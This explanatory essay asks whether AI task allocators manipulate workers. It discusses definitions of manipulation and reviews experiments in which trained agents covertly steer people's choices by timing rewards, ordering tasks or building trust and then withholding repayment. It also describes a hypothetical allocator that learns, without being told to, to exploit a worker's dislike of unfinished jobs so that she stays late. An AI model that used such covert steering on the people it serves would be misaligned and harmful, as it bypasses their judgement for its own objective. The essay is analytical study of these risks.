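# Whether AI systems that assign work can manipulate the people who do it

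## What a system that only assigns tasks can influence, and when influence is manipulation

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing made it familiar. *Algorithmic Management* (Benlian, Wiener and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Uber, for which about 3.5 million freelance drivers made more than 7 billion trips in 2019. Most Uber drivers never deal with a manager in person. Software matches them with passengers and directs, evaluates, rewards and occasionally fires them. People still design most of these arrangements, but programs carry them out and send the results to workers' phones. Parcel carriers and warehouses use similar methods with ordinary employees, usually to help human supervisors.

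A task allocator outputs only assignments: who does which task, when, on what terms and with what description. It doesn't converse with workers, and one who receives a job number and a shelf location might reasonably think that it cannot influence how anyone thinks. Whether that is right depends on how much an assignment can contain and on what counts as manipulation.

### The levers

In a hypothetical warehouse, an allocator sends one job at a time to each worker's handset. There are eight kinds of job, and one worker, Ines, does about twenty a day. The allocator can affect her in six ways.

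- It selects the worker. A crate of broken glass needs sorting, and the job goes to Ines because she has never refused one.
- It orders and times the work. A quick, pleasant job arrives at 5:55, five minutes before her shift ends.
- It chooses the content. For a month Ines inspects nothing but returned goods from one supplier, and she comes to think that everything the supplier makes is faulty.
- It describes the task. The same box, for the same pay, can appear as "order 4417" or as "urgent hospital order". A change of description that leaves the task and its pay alone is called framing.
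- It sets pay and feedback. The loading bay carries a two-euro bonus on some days, and a green tick follows every fast job.
- It leaves things out. Ines learns that a job involves lifting thirty kilos only after she has accepted it.

A system can make the same assignment for different reasons. It may give Ines a heavy job because she is the strongest person on the floor, or because she doesn't complain.

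These levers overlap with a broader, widely used scheme. In *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research on workplace algorithms, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) identified six mechanisms by which employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and recommending what they should do, evaluate them by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. A system that only assigns tasks can directly restrict, recommend and reward. It uses recorded behaviour as data, and ratings matter once they decide who gets the good jobs. It can also replace a worker without dismissing her, by sending her no work. Kellogg and colleagues include manipulation among the experiences of workers under such control, and they note that software can restrict information covertly and instantly, which an assembly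 line could not do.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, and this is the most influential definition in the field. Its example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so late hours mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she appeals openly to the team's own reasons and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them, but they understand what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in. If she threatens to fire them but has no authority to do so, she manipulates them, because they decide on a false picture of their options.

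Deception is only one means of manipulation. People judge the same facts differently when the wording changes, give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and chase round-number goals that have no value in themselves. Someone who knows this can steer them with true statements. Susser and colleagues describe manipulative practices as hidden, as exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and as targeted at particular people. Only the first feature is strictly necessary. Exploiting a weakness is how the influence works, and targeting strengthens it. They also call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that an attempt that fails to affect anyone's decision is not manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar idea, influence exerted to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding.

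Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, and offers them drinks, so that they relapse and lose a promotion to him. He does this openly, yet it still looks like manipulation. Guilt trips and nagging are similar cases. Susser and colleagues reply that if a person sees the pressure and can't resist it, they are being coerced, and if they could resist but don't, they are making a decision for bad reasons. That reply keeps the categories distinct but departs somewhat from how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". Klenk prefers to define manipulation as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the target any good reason to go along. The safest definition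 of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually without their noticing.

For software, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the idea into four parts.

A system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour or state of mind if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Suppose the warehouse allocator's reward is the number of parcels that leave each day. That number depends partly on whether Ines stays past six, so the allocator could increase its reward by influencing her decision to go home. It may not learn to do this if it has too little data or training.

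Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mark out systems that reliably act on such incentives. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether such a system is conscious, and they insist that its intent doesn't excuse its designers.

Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether software influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

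Harm means, roughly, that the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted. This is hard to judge because it is unclear whether Ines would otherwise have had a random sequence of jobs, a human foreman, or a rival firm's software. Carroll and colleagues also warn against counting all influence as harmful. Their example is a system that assigns maths exercises in an order that helps students learn faster. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it has to change their beliefs to be useful.

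### Manipulation that nobody planned

Suppose the warehouse's engineers give the allocator one goal, parcels per day, and let it learn by trial and error. At first it varies the order of jobs more or less at random. On some days Ines gets a short job at 5:55. She dislikes leaving things half done, so she finishes at 6:10, and the day's parcel count goes up a little. Training makes the allocator slightly more likely to repeat whatever preceded a higher count. After some weeks Ines gets a short job at 5:55 nearly every evening. Her colleague Tom doesn't mind leaving jobs unfinished but likes to complete a set of ten, and he gets his ninth job at the same time.

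The system learned its targeting from the data; nobody wrote a rule about unfinished work. An engineer who read the code would find a parcel count and a learning procedure. The system can exploit a weakness without anyone at the company knowing what it is.

According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulation is more likely when a system optimises over a long horizon or imitates human behaviour. A system that optimises over months can shift a person in small steps, which a system judged on each single choice cannot do. Language models train on human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, so an allocator that uses one to write its job descriptions may write manipulative ones even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

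Susser and colleagues think that manipulation requires intent. In their view, people know that hidden causes act on them all the time, but they don't expect deliberate meddling, and that is what makes them feel like puppets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also includes the word "deliberately" in its definition. Requiring intent sensibly excludes cases like one in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), in which Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles the ex-partner he used to drink with and immediately wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires and bypassed his reasoning, but has plainly not manipulated him. Without some condition like intent, the definition would count this as manipulation. It would also count an allocator that sends one badly timed job during random exploration.

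But if manipulation required human intent, the 5:55 job would not count at all. The machine version of intent helps, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends using it to tell chance from a systematic pattern, but Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to measure it. The Cardiff article suggests a better test, in which behaviour is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and if that tendency is part of the reason the behaviour is there. The stranger's face fails the second condition because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the face is as it is. The system sends the 5:55 job because it keeps Ines in the building, so the job meets that condition.

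For a task allocator, this has the great advantage that someone can check it. They could lock the building at six, so that a late job can no longer keep anyone late, let the system go on learning, and see whether the short jobs still arrive at 5:55. If the jobs stop, their effect on Ines was the reason for them. Intent still matters in deciding whom to blame, but nobody has to settle it before asking what the system is doing to her.

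### Why this might be nothing more than management

A good objection to all of this is that managers have always decided who does what, in what order and for how much, and have always tried to make dull jobs sound appealing. Nyman's *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges* traces the current enthusiasm for software that prompts workers back to Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to measure work and teach workers the best way to do it, and to Elton Mayo, who concluded in the early twentieth century that managers should attend to the social life of the workplace. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, shifts people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or much altering its cost. Few people mind when an employer nudges them by putting salad at the front of the canteen.

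The objection has a stronger form, which is that choosing an influence can't be wrong if some influence is unavoidable. Some job has to arrive at 5:55, and every task needs a description, which will lean one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses this defence with the example of a surgeon who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and must put one first even if she gives both.

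The encyclopedia's reply is that a particular influence isn't justified just because some influence was inevitable. Passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, for example, but that doesn't entitle Jones to use the crush to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

A remark by Susser and colleagues about cigarette packets helps show where ordinary management ends and manipulation begins. Smokers don't know the psychology behind a picture of a diseased lung, but they guess correctly why it is there, so the influence is not hidden in the sense that matters. People rely on assumptions like this, and manipulation makes them false. A warehouse worker assumes that the order of her jobs depends on the trucks and the shelves. While that is true, it doesn't matter that she has never seen the schedule. If the system instead orders her jobs using a record of what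 stops her from going home, her assumption is false and she has no way of noticing.

A foreman who did the same thing on purpose would be manipulating her too, but the software has greater reach. The foreman would need to know every worker's weak spot and track it daily, while a learning system does this for thousands of people as a by-product of counting parcels. Whether the steering is harmful also depends on whose interest it serves. Nyman points out that advocates of AI-driven nudges at work tacitly assume that workers and the organisation have no conflict of interest. Where that assumption holds, most of the ways a system can steer workers are harmless, but it often doesn't hold for hours and pay.

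The objectors are right, though, that most of what an allocator does is ordinary management, and that anyone who calls an assignment manipulative should be able to say how it differs.

### Four questions

The definitions yield a short test.

1. Did the system hide information that mattered to the worker's decision, or give false information?
2. Did it exploit a known weakness in how people decide?
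3. Did the worker lose by it?
4. Would disclosure have removed the effect?

The question about information comes from the hidden-influence view and from the wide agreement that deceiving people is a way to manipulate them. The weakness may be one that psychologists have documented or one that shows up only in the system's data about Ines. The question about loss concerns what Carroll and colleagues call harm. The question about disclosure comes from the philosopher Alan Strudler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests this experimentally with an interface that discloses manipulation during a chatbot conversation, and measures how far people's beliefs shift.

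The answers do not add up to a score. Influence that exploits a weakness and is concealed is clearly manipulation. A falsehood that changes what the worker does is enough without any further weakness, so labelling a garden-centre order "urgent hospital order" is manipulation even if Ines is paid the same and enjoys the work more. The worker doesn't have to lose anything either, though a loss makes the wrong worse. People object to being steered even for their own good, and according to the encyclopedia, few, if any, philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

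The two-euro bonus on the loading bay is an open incentive if the handset shows both the bonus and what the work involves. Nothing is hidden, no bias is exploited, and the bonus works because Ines knows about it. By contrast, she doesn't know why the 5:55 job arrives when it does. It plays on her dislike of unfinished work and takes ten minutes of her own time each evening. If the handset displayed "we send you short jobs now because you tend to stay and finish them", she would probably go home.

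A harder case is a message telling Ines that she is two jobs away from a target that carries no reward. People are known to be weak to the pull of a goal, and disclosure might change nothing because there is little left to disclose. Susser and colleagues judged similar messages to Uber drivers not to be manipulative, as they were neither hidden nor much targeted. On Klenk's account, they could well be manipulative. So when an effect survives disclosure, the worker may be content with the arrangement, or the weakness may work even on people who know about it. Only her answer to the question about loss, and whether she would choose the arrangement again, can help to tell which explanation is right.

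All four questions are partly factual, so answering them requires evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation* makes this point against Susser and colleagues' account of online technology. It argues that calling the technology manipulative is not enough to show that it deprives people of their autonomy, and that this claim needs empirical testing.

### How much an assignment can carry

One way to try to rule out manipulation is to limit how much the system can say. For the warehouse, this amount is easy to calculate. Choosing one of eight kinds of job conveys at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. Twenty choices a day convey at most 20 × 3 = 60 bits, enough to pick out one of 8²⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible working days. The true figure is lower, because trucks have to be unloaded regardless of the message, and Ines would have to know the code to read it.

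Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, allowing for its predictability, so the sixty bits in the day's assignments hold about as much as one short sentence. Twenty free-text job descriptions of 200 characters each carry about 4,000 bits, some 67 times as much, and Ines can read them without a code. Anyone worried that an allocator will argue workers into something, or pass instructions through them, should therefore start by removing its free text. Fixing the day's work in advance does much less than one would expect, because twenty different jobs can be put in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the order alone can still carry 61 bits.

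But the limit only restricts how many different messages the system can send Ines. Any one of them can still have a large effect on her, since a single bit is enough to assign her to the night shift for a year.

The gap is even wider with rewards, because there is no message to decode. Suppose Ines chooses between packing and the loading bay each afternoon, and the allocator decides each time which of the two will carry a bonus, so it sends one bit per choice. She learns from experience that the bay has paid well lately, so she goes back to it, and she may still prefer it after the bonuses stop. The effect builds up over weeks. The system also sees each of her choices before it places the next bonus, so it can adapt to her however little it sends. Experimenters have since built an algorithm that steers people's choices in this way, by deciding only when each option pays.

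## Experiments in which an algorithm steers choices by placing rewards and ordering tasks

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an algorithm to steer people's choices, using a method that needs records of how people have behaved but no psychological theory. They tried it on three simple games. The algorithm decided when each of two options gave a reward in the first game, the order in which shapes appeared on a screen in the second, and how much of an investment to pay back in the third.

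### How the algorithm learns to steer

The researchers first train a recurrent neural network on data from people who played the game under ordinary conditions. This type of network carries a memory from one round to the next. After each round, it receives the person's last choice and its result, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit what people did. The researchers can then use it as a simulated player for thousands of games.

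Next they train a second program, the agent, against this simulated player, whose network stays frozen during this stage. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. In the simplest game, it scores a point whenever the simulated player picks an option the researchers named in advance. A reward placed now can affect every later choice, so the agent learns to plan over the whole game.

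Finally, the agent interacts with real people. The first network no longer makes choices, but it still tracks the person's moves and updates its memory, which the agent uses to decide what to do next.

The researchers used a simulated player because an agent needs far more practice games than people could play with it. An employer with years of records could do the same, and workers would notice nothing until the last stage.

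### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the two-option game, a person clicks on a left or right square 100 times. A smiley face means the click earned a cent, and a sad face means it didn't. Before each click, the agent decides whether to place a reward on the left square, the right square, both or neither, and it can't change this afterwards. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so neither square is better than the other.

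Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated player on data from 484 people and then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two equally good options. The agent had achieved 76.4% against its simulated player, about six points higher than with real people.

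A simple model of learning helps to show how this is possible. In Q-learning, a person keeps a running estimate Q of what each option is worth and, after a result r, changes the estimate for the option they chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets how fast the person learns. The estimate for the option the person did not choose does not change, because they never see whether it had a reward. The agent can therefore place a reward on that option without affecting the person's estimates.

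In an invented game of ten rounds, the algorithm must place four rewards on each side and tries to steer the player to the left. The player starts with both estimates at 0.5 and updates them with a learning rate of α = 0.2. The player's first pick happens to be left, and after that the player always picks the side with the higher estimate.

| Round | Left pays? | Right pays? | Choice | Result | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
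|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | left | reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | no | left | reward | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | yes | left | nothing | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | yes | left | nothing | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | no | right | nothing | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 6 | yes | no | left | reward | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 7 | no | yes | left | nothing | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 8 | no | yes | left | nothing | 0.35 | 0.40 |
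| 9 | no | no | right | nothing | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 10 | yes | no | left | reward | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Each side had a reward in four of the ten rounds, but the player went left eight times and found four rewards, and went right twice and found none. An agent that knows the formula can work out that the player will try right in rounds 5 and 9, so it places right's rewards in rounds 3, 4, 7 and 8 instead. The agent never makes a false statement, and it delivers every reward the player finds, but the player still ends up with a false belief about which side is better.

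Real people are less predictable, and the trained agent's tactics were more varied. In simulations, it first placed several rewards in a row on the target, then spaced them out to save some for later. When the simulated player chose the other side, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try on the other side, and the agent used up one of the other side's rewards in the round when the player returned.

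### The same method with well-paid jobs

Suppose Ines chooses each afternoon between packing and the loading bay. Over 100 afternoons, each job must carry a five-euro bonus 25 times, and she finds out only at the end of her shift whether the job she chose carried one. The company is short of people at the bay. When the allocator predicts that she will go there, it places one of packing's 25 bonuses that day. It leaves packing without a bonus on days when she seems likely to try it.

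If this worked as well on Ines as it did on the participants, she would spend 70 afternoons at the bay instead of 50. The company would get 20 extra afternoons there without offering more bonuses, and it could truthfully announce that both jobs carry the same number of bonuses. That would be manipulation, because the allocator conceals that the timing of the bonuses depends on her and exploits her habit of judging a job by what it has paid her. If the handset showed both jobs' bonuses before she chose, she could take whichever job paid one that day.

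An inspector would have to compare the bonuses with the worker's choices, because counting the bonuses alone would reveal nothing wrong. If the timing didn't depend on her choices, about a quarter of the 30 afternoons she spent packing, seven or eight of them, should carry a bonus. If many workers who chose packing received bonuses clearly less often than that, the timing probably did depend on their choices.

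### The choice engineering competition

The two-option game came from a contest in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to design reward schedules with the same 100 rounds and the same 25 rewards on each side. The schedule that got people to choose the target most often would win. They wanted to test whether "choice engineering", using quantitative models to shape choices, would beat the rules of thumb that psychologists and governments use to design nudges.

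Contestants could submit either a schedule fixed in advance and identical for everyone, or a program that adapted to each person's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, but a computer can search for a strong one using a good model of how people learn.

In the organisers' own simulations, a schedule's success depended on whether it was designed for the right model of the learner. Against a simulated Q-learner, a fixed schedule designed for Q-learning produced a 64% preference for the target. A rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other side's at the end, produced 55%. A schedule designed for CATIE, a different model of learning, produced 53%, slightly less than the rule of thumb.

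With real people, the CATIE schedule did much better. Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein reported the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and concluded that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the winning model as CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends in rewards. The CATIE schedule beat the schedules that contestants had built on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

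That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the strongest entry was based on intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an adaptive program called RaCaS, which led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry, fixed or adaptive. The best fixed schedule reached roughly 65%, so CATIE can only have won among fixed schedules. Even there, its margin over intuition may have been small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the program's designers, reports that their own intuitive fixed schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the best fixed schedule.

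Colleagues who tried out early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the designers of RaCaS built in a pattern for people to find. At first every second click on the target earns a reward, later every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, so there is always a slightly new pattern to discover. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. RaCaS places the other side's rewards in rounds where the target also has one, or saves them for the end of the game, when a person attached to the pattern is unlikely to try the other side.

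The contest had 3,521 participants, and 262 of them faced RaCaS. Those 262 collected about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. Each reward was worth a cent, so the steering cost people about three cents.

RaCaS also roughly replicates the earlier result. Two separate teams steered people in the same game for the same pay, one with neural networks and the other with a hand-written rule, and both reached about 70%. An employer would not need advanced machine learning to steer workers this way.

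Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare the effect of RaCaS, 1.16 standard deviations, with the average effect found in a meta-analysis of nudges. That average was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The comparison favors RaCaS, since many of those nudges had one chance to work, in the middle of ordinary life, while RaCaS could influence 100 choices in a row by someone paying attention. But a task allocator has much the same advantage, because it deals with the same people many times a day.

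### Changing only the order

In the second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, participants saw 350 shapes, one after another. They had to press the space bar for the common kind and do nothing for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The algorithm placed no rewards and could only choose where in the sequence the rare shapes appeared. It had learned from the data of 770 earlier participants but received no information about how the current participant was doing.

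When the rare shapes came at random, people made 9.5 errors on average. When the agent arranged them, a new group of 139 people averaged 11.7, about 23% more. The agent placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people are more likely to press by habit. It did not put them all at the end, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The effect is modest, but the task gives an algorithm very few ways to influence people.

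Checking returned goods for rare defects is similar work. A scheduler that moved the defective items towards the end of the shift could make an inspector miss more of them, even if the items and the pay stayed the same. An error rate used to judge the inspector would then partly reflect the schedule. A scheduler designed to reduce errors could use the same knowledge.

Evidence from more realistic work is mixed. An earlier study of radiologists found that those who departed from the default order of their queue, especially by doing easy cases first, worked more slowly. The study estimated that taking away this freedom would have raised annual profits by about 3%. But the radiologists chose their own order, so the study could not separate the effect of the order from the traits of the people who preferred it.

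*What's in a Queue?* (2026) separates the effect of task sequence from differences between the people who choose it, in an experiment where participants fill warehouse-style orders of varying difficulty. When participants chose their own sequence, those who did easy jobs first performed worse, but mainly because weaker performers tended to choose that sequence. Participants who were assigned easy jobs first picked items more accurately than those who worked in order of arrival or chose for themselves, though imposing a sequence may have slowed the most capable workers. In other experiments, professional auditors generally did worse when the easier task came before the harder one.

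An allocator trained only on past records could repeat the mistake in the radiology study. Because easy-first ordering is correlated with poor work in those records, the allocator would stop assigning jobs in that order and lose the accuracy that the order adds.

*What's in a Queue?* also tested the effect of letting people see the work ahead. People were briefly more productive when a new job appeared on the screen. Hiding both the queue and the arrivals made no difference in the long run, so an employer who timed the release of jobs to hurry people might speed them up for only a few minutes.

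### Generosity as a tool

The third experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues used a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the participant received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any part of them with the agent. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent chose how much of the tripled sum to return, from nothing to all of it in steps of a quarter. The training data came from 232 people who had received random repayments and generally invested more after a generous one.

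The researchers trained two agents on this one set of data. The first had to earn as much as possible for itself, and 209 people played against it. The second had to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible, and 155 people played against it. Both largely succeeded. The first agent earned more than the second agent or random repayment did, and the second left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings.

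The selfish agent started with high repayments, which drew larger investments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an early investment was very low, the agent returned up to 75% to encourage the person to invest more. The fair agent was also generous early on, but later its repayments tracked the investments. If someone invested 10 of their 20 units, the agent received 30 and gave back about a third, leaving each side with about 20.

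The two agents would have been hard to tell apart in the early rounds, because both were building trust. Similarly, a new courier who got the best routes for a month could not tell from the routes alone whether the platform was helping them learn the job or trying to get them to give up their other work before the routes got worse.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages to build something closer to a task allocator. Four players depended on a common pool of 200 units, and a "manager" decided how much each received in every round. Players could keep their share or put some of it back, and whatever they put back grew by 40%. The game ended if the pool ran out.

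Simple rules worked badly. When the manager gave everyone equal shares, people tended to keep what they got and the pool usually collapsed. When it gave people shares in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The trained manager cut such players off for between one and five rounds, then made a generous offer to draw them back. Its groups earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, with earnings spread more equally among players.

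The researchers then wrote a plain rule that imitated the trained manager. If R is the size of the pool, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. At 180 units it divides only about a tenth equally, and when the pool is full it divides everything equally. The researchers explained this rule to the players in words, but told players under the trained manager only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explained rule produced about as much money as the trained manager. Players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. A retrained manager later earned slightly more than the rule but divided the money less equally.

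This is encouraging evidence that allocation can change people's behaviour without concealment. It doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two managers also followed different rules. It also concerns an allocator that worked for the players, whereas the agent in the two-option game worked against its players and relied on their not knowing what they had missed.

### How far this carries to work

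The most obvious limits are in the set-up. The two-option game lasts for 100 clicks with a cent at stake on each, so players have little reason to keep checking the other option. People whose rent depended on their choices would check more often, but they would also follow the bonuses more eagerly, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would weaken or strengthen the steering. A job also usually offers more than two options, which gives an allocator more places to put rewards where nobody will find them but makes each person's next choice harder to predict. None of the reward-placing experiments tested this.

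A policy tuned to one kind of learner also does much worse on another. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the agent they had trained on human data against simulated Q-learners, its score fell from 76.4% to 55.2%. The agent they had trained on Q-learners scored 73.8% against Q-learners and 58.1% against the simulated human. Both tests used simulated players, so they do not show how much worse an agent would do when moved from one group of people to another. They do suggest that an allocator bought from a supplier and trained on a different workforce might steer rather poorly at first.

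This offers limited protection, because large employers have data on their own workers. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses 617,871 choices by 862 people in a game with four options. With that much data, neural networks captured patterns that basic learning models missed. A ride-hailing company records far more choices than that. RaCaS also had no quantitative model of its players, so it did not depend on such a model being accurate.

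A model that predicts people's choices well can still be a poor substitute for them when training an agent. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the example of a model that assumes people will mostly repeat their last choice. It predicts the next choice in a two-option game reasonably well, because people often do repeat themselves. But when it plays a whole game by itself, it keeps picking the same option, unlike a person. An agent trained against this simulated player would learn nothing useful about rewards, because the player doesn't respond to them. Dezfouli and colleagues raise a related problem: their agent pushes people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the simulated player is least reliable.

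Steering may also become harder over time, because a job can last for years and gives people more chance to grow suspicious than a short game does. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people repeatedly negotiated a lane merge with a robot. A robot that openly gave way earned a median trust rating of 5, but people learned to take advantage of it. One designed purely to influence people made them yield, but their trust fell to 2. A version that adjusted its behaviour made people yield just as well and kept trust at 3, so a system can keep steering people while losing less of their trust. In the game with the common pool, the trained manager's advantage grew over three successive games, but those players gained from being steered.

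The participants in all the reward-placing games also sat alone at a screen, whereas workers talk to each other. If Tom collects a packing bonus on an afternoon when Ines is at the bay, he can tell her about it, and the allocator's steering depends on her not finding out. Talking protects workers only while bonuses are attached to jobs. Once the allocator sets bonuses separately for each worker, Ines can't infer from Tom's packing bonus what she would have earned there.

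## Experiments that change only how a task is described

Researchers tested the effects of framing, or changing only how a task is described, long before language models could write the descriptions. They ran most of their experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where an employer can give thousands of workers the same job and vary one paragraph of the instructions.

### The same images with three descriptions

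For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to click the centre of every cell in medical images. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the next, and so on down to two cents, and they could stop after any image. They didn't know they were in an experiment.

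Workers were randomly assigned to one of three descriptions of the task. The first group was told that cancer researchers had more images than they could label and needed help. Their instructions thanked them and called the targets "tumor cells". The second group got the same instructions, except that they called the targets "objects of interest", didn't thank the workers and gave no reason for the work. The third group got the second group's instructions plus a notice that the employer was only testing its system and would pay them but not save any of their work.

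| | Medical purpose | No context | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The medical purpose brought in more people and kept them working longer. The share who labelled five or more images rose by 8.5 percentage points, or almost a quarter, while accuracy hardly changed. People who saw the discard notice labelled about as many images as the group without context, but they were less accurate, by about seven percentage points in Chandler and Kapelner's analysis of individual images. That is unsurprising, because the notice changed a fact about the job as well as its description, and people who know that nobody will use their work have little reason to aim for the exact centre.

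Hourly pay was lower in the medical group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The pay scale also explains part of the difference, because people who keep going move on to images that pay less.

Chandler and Kapelner acknowledge that their study required deception, since no cancer researcher needed the results. They had made the images in Photoshop by pasting the same 90 cells onto a few believable backgrounds, and nothing in the images revealed the deception. The extra work in the medical group therefore measures how people respond to a false purpose. Workers who finished rated the medical version 4.4 out of 5 for meaning, against 3.5 for the version without context, and one wrote that it felt like "a privilege to work on something so important".

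### Messages about the employer

A task description can also cover who the work is for. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether people ask for less money after reading that an employer does good.

In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Mechanical Turk and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. The 434 people in the final sample each marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. A computer then picked an amount at random and gave the job, at that price, only to those who had said they would take it. People had reason to answer honestly, because asking for more couldn't raise the price and might lose them the job. On average, people who had read about the company's gifts to charity would work for 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for those who hadn't. The gap is about 11%, but the evidence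 for it is weak by the usual statistical standard.

The response was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings than it was on average. They asked for about seven cents more than other workers did without the message, but gave up about six of those seven cents when they saw it.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on the freelancing site Elance. Of 79 applicants, 41 read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 that the others bid. The size of this difference is uncertain because a few people who hadn't read the message bid very high. When Burbano removed the extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants, the gap shrank from $58 to about $30.

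Among people in the first experiment who had read the message about the company's charitable giving, those who told Burbano they took it as a sign that the employer treats workers well asked for about four cents less than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense in a market where workers deal with strangers who may refuse to pay. On this account, workers accept less from an employer they expect to be fair. If that expectation is wrong, they have given up money for nothing, even if the message was true.

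In *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, Burbano (2019) found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work. Workers who already cared about helping others responded most.

### Bonuses described as losses

People tend to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. Tanjim Hossain and John List used this in an experiment at a Chinese electronics company. They promised some workers a bonus at the end of the week if productivity reached a threshold. Others got a salary enhancement of equal value, which the company took back if that week's productivity fell short. A worker's final pay for a given output was the same either way, but teams produced more when they stood to lose the money.

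Later evidence supports the idea much less. A pooled analysis of 26 experiments found that describing a reward as a potential loss raised output by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but by only 0.02 in the field. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's results spread around the average.) Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the laboratory figure to 0.02 as well.

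Presenting a bonus as money that workers could lose can even reduce sales. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships got their sales bonuses before or after the sales period. Dealers paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. An earlier version of the paper reported that these dealers sold 5% fewer vehicles, losing $45 million in revenue over four months. The published version describes the estimate as somewhat imprecise but still reports strong signs of harm. One explanation is that people who fear losing money take costly precautions and divide their effort badly among their tasks.

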